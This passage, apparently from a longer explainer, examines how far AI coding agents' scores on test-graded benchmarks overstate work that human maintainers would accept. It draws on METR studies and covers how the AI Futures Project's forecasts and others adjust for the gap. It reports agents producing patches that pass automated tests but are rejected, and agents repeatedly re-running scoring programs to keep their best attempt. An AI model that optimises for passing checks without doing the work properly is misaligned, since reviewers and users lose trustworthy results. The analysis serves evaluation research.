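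### How could we tell which is happening?

METR's comparison of the two graders is consistent with all three cases because its interval for the difference in doubling times is so wide. The clearest evidence would come from repeating the blind reviews on the same tasks with each generation of models. Every round would need to include fixes written by people, because otherwise a change in the reviewers' standards could be mistaken for a change in the models.

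After one year, the ratio would be 14 if it is growing, 7 if it is constant and 3.5 if it is shrinking. METR says the error bars on a single horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so these ratios could be hard to tell apart. After two years, the ratios would be 28, 7 and about 2, which a careful study could probably distinguish.

Researchers could get an early indication of whether the ratio between the two time horizons will change by comparing how fast one model's success rate falls with task length under tests and under review. If it falls faster under review, the ratio will probably grow as horizons get longer. This comparison needs tasks that range from minutes to days, and SWE-bench issues are too similar in length. Researchers could also track the share of test-passing work that reviewers accept at a fixed task length. A stable share suggests a roughly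 constant ratio, provided the share doesn't fall as tasks get longer.

### How do forecasting models handle it?

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Its two methods treat success on automated tests differently.

One forecasting method extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough. Lifland thought an 80% time horizon of 6 months would be enough if measured on real work against the best engineers. On METR's tasks, he required 10 years, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. Going from 6 months to 10 years would take 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at the forecast's median doubling time of 4.5 months.

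That factor covers more than the grader. Lifland guessed that poor feedback was the most important feature of real work missing from METR's tasks, but he also allowed for the people METR had timed, who were competent but not the best and were new to the code. In the other direction, he noted that some of METR's programs score more harshly than real work would. A forecaster who adopts the 10-year requirement and also divides horizons by seven would count part of the same difficulty twice.

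The other method starts from the date when AI reaches a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, and adds time for abilities that RE-Bench doesn't measure. The addition closest to the gap, called "feedback loops", is the time AI needs to go from working with clear instructions and unit tests to succeeding with only a vague description of the project.

| Forecaster | Months added (median) | 80% interval |
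|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6 | 0.8 to 45 |
| Jurkovic | 3 | 0.5 to 18 |
| FutureSearch, a forecasting company | 18.3 | 1.7 to 58 |

These figures are in months at the 2024 rate of progress, so the actual time would be shorter if progress sped up. Lifland and Jurkovic based theirs partly on how much worse agents do on RE-Bench when they can't keep the highest-scoring of several attempts. FutureSearch noted that agents ran the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so agents would lose more than the experts without it.

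Jurkovic also compared success on METR's "messier" tasks with success on its tidier ones. On tasks under an hour, the best result on messy tasks came 15 months after a model had done equally well on tidy ones. On longer tasks, the lag was 7 months, close to the 8 to 11 months that a ratio of 7 implies at recent growth rates. But the lag measures something different from the ratio, because programs scored both the messy and the tidy tasks.

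None of the steps requires code that a maintainer would accept. An agent could work out a vague request and still write a correct program so badly that nobody would want to maintain it. The forecast could account for this only in its final step, for unknown difficulties, to which Lifland gave 5.5 months.

The AI Futures Project's newer model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), again extends METR's trend and guesses what horizon would be enough, this time for an "automated coder" that could replace a company's whole coding staff. Kokotajlo wondered there whether the required horizon was one month or 100 years. By April 2026, he had lowered his estimate of it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

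Lifland still required 125 years. Replying to a reader on AI Futures Project's website, he calculated that using his requirement instead of Kokotajlo's would move the predicted date from October 2028 to December 2029. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, a 125-fold increase would take 31 months. It takes 14 in the model because each doubling can come faster than the last and AI can speed up AI research. Multiplying Kokotajlo's requirement by seven would therefore delay his date by less than 14 months. The delay would be longer if the model overestimates this acceleration.

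These models use 80% time horizons, which can't be calculated directly from METR's review data. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so even the original developers' work would fall short of 80%. Relative to that human baseline, the threshold would be 54%, which is 80% of 68%.

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, if good data existed. In 2026, the project added this method and gave it the most weight. A speed-up measured on finished work already accounts for the time people spend reviewing and repairing the AI's code, so it needs no separate correction for the gap. But the available estimates rely partly on employees' own impressions, and METR considers the results of its second trial very weak evidence.

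### What does a benchmark score tell us?

A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't mean that a model can do 80% of such work unaided. If maintainers accepted the same share of passing patches as in METR's March 2026 study, they would merge about 31 patches for every 100 issues, or 46 after adjusting for their strictness. The work would also not be unaided, because someone would have to check the patches to find the acceptable ones. The issues are also easier to delegate than real work, because someone has already decided that each was worth fixing and that the fix could be tested.

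METR warns that a 50% time horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can hand over all tasks shorter than X. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are damaging or hard to notice. Longer horizons also don't reduce supervision proportionally, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take more work to fix.

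### What if a benchmark is saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. On a test-graded benchmark, those models pass almost all the tests, but reviewers can still reject their work. If a model passed the tests on every issue and maintainers accepted 58% of the patches, as in METR's adjusted results, they would still reject 42 of every 100.

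Saturation also makes it harder to see whether the gap is closing. Suppose one model passes 98% of the tasks and reviewers accept 55% of its work. Its successor also passes 98%, and reviewers accept 65%. The gap has shrunk by 10 points, but the test score had almost no room to rise. On harder tasks, the successor might have gained 20 points on the tests and 10 points with reviewers, which would widen the gap.

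A few broken tasks can also cap a benchmark's scores below 100%, which hides how reliable a model is. METR gives the example of a benchmark capped at 98%, where every model's 99% time horizon is measured as zero. Measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks.

METR's own tasks are close to the limit of what they can measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set. An online post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, argues that with horizons now growing about tenfold a year, at least one of three things must be true: growth will soon slow, AI will match people at most work by the late 2020s, or models can reach the top of the benchmarks without being able to do so. The review gap is one way the third could happen, since a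 model can score at the top of a test-graded scale while people still reject much of its work.

### Disagreements about what to conclude

After its maintainer study, METR asked forecasters to treat benchmarks "as one piece of evidence, rather than as decisive". It did not claim that the gap is a limit on what agents can do.

Online commenters on METR's August 2025 study disagreed about how much it should change forecasts. One took it as a reason not to base predictions heavily on time horizons. Another agreed that it was a reason for caution but still considered the time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence available. These views are compatible, because the best available evidence can still be poor. In April 2026, AI Futures Project similarly called METR's trend flawed but the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding.

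A third reader expected the problem to disappear within about a year as developers found ways to train models on work that is hard to check. More than a year later, the best models still fail many FrontierCode tasks, so the prediction looks too optimistic.

A more basic objection is that maintainers' standards may be the wrong ones to use. In its August 2025 study, METR considered the possibility that documentation and tidy formatting matter less to AI systems, which remember more, type faster and cost less than human developers. If agents maintained the code, a patch that a scikit-learn maintainer would refuse might be good enough, and a forecast adjusted for such refusals would give too late a date.

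METR thought this somewhat unlikely, because the same qualities become more useful as projects get larger and more complex. The decay of agents' code in *SlopCodeBench* offers some support for this reasoning, though the decay may not have caused their failures.

Greenblatt's experience suggests that good tests can partly make up for bad code. He had agents work on two very large software projects with little supervision, and Redwood Research reports that they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code quality was low and he had to remind the agents to clean up, but they could keep testing the program and fixing what failed. He had expected time horizons on easily checked tasks like these to be 4 times longer than on METR's tasks, and now believes they are about 20 times longer.

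He thinks most AI research isn't easy to check, because experiments are expensive to run or need judgment to interpret. He still raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, partly because strong performance on easily checked work could speed up the rest.
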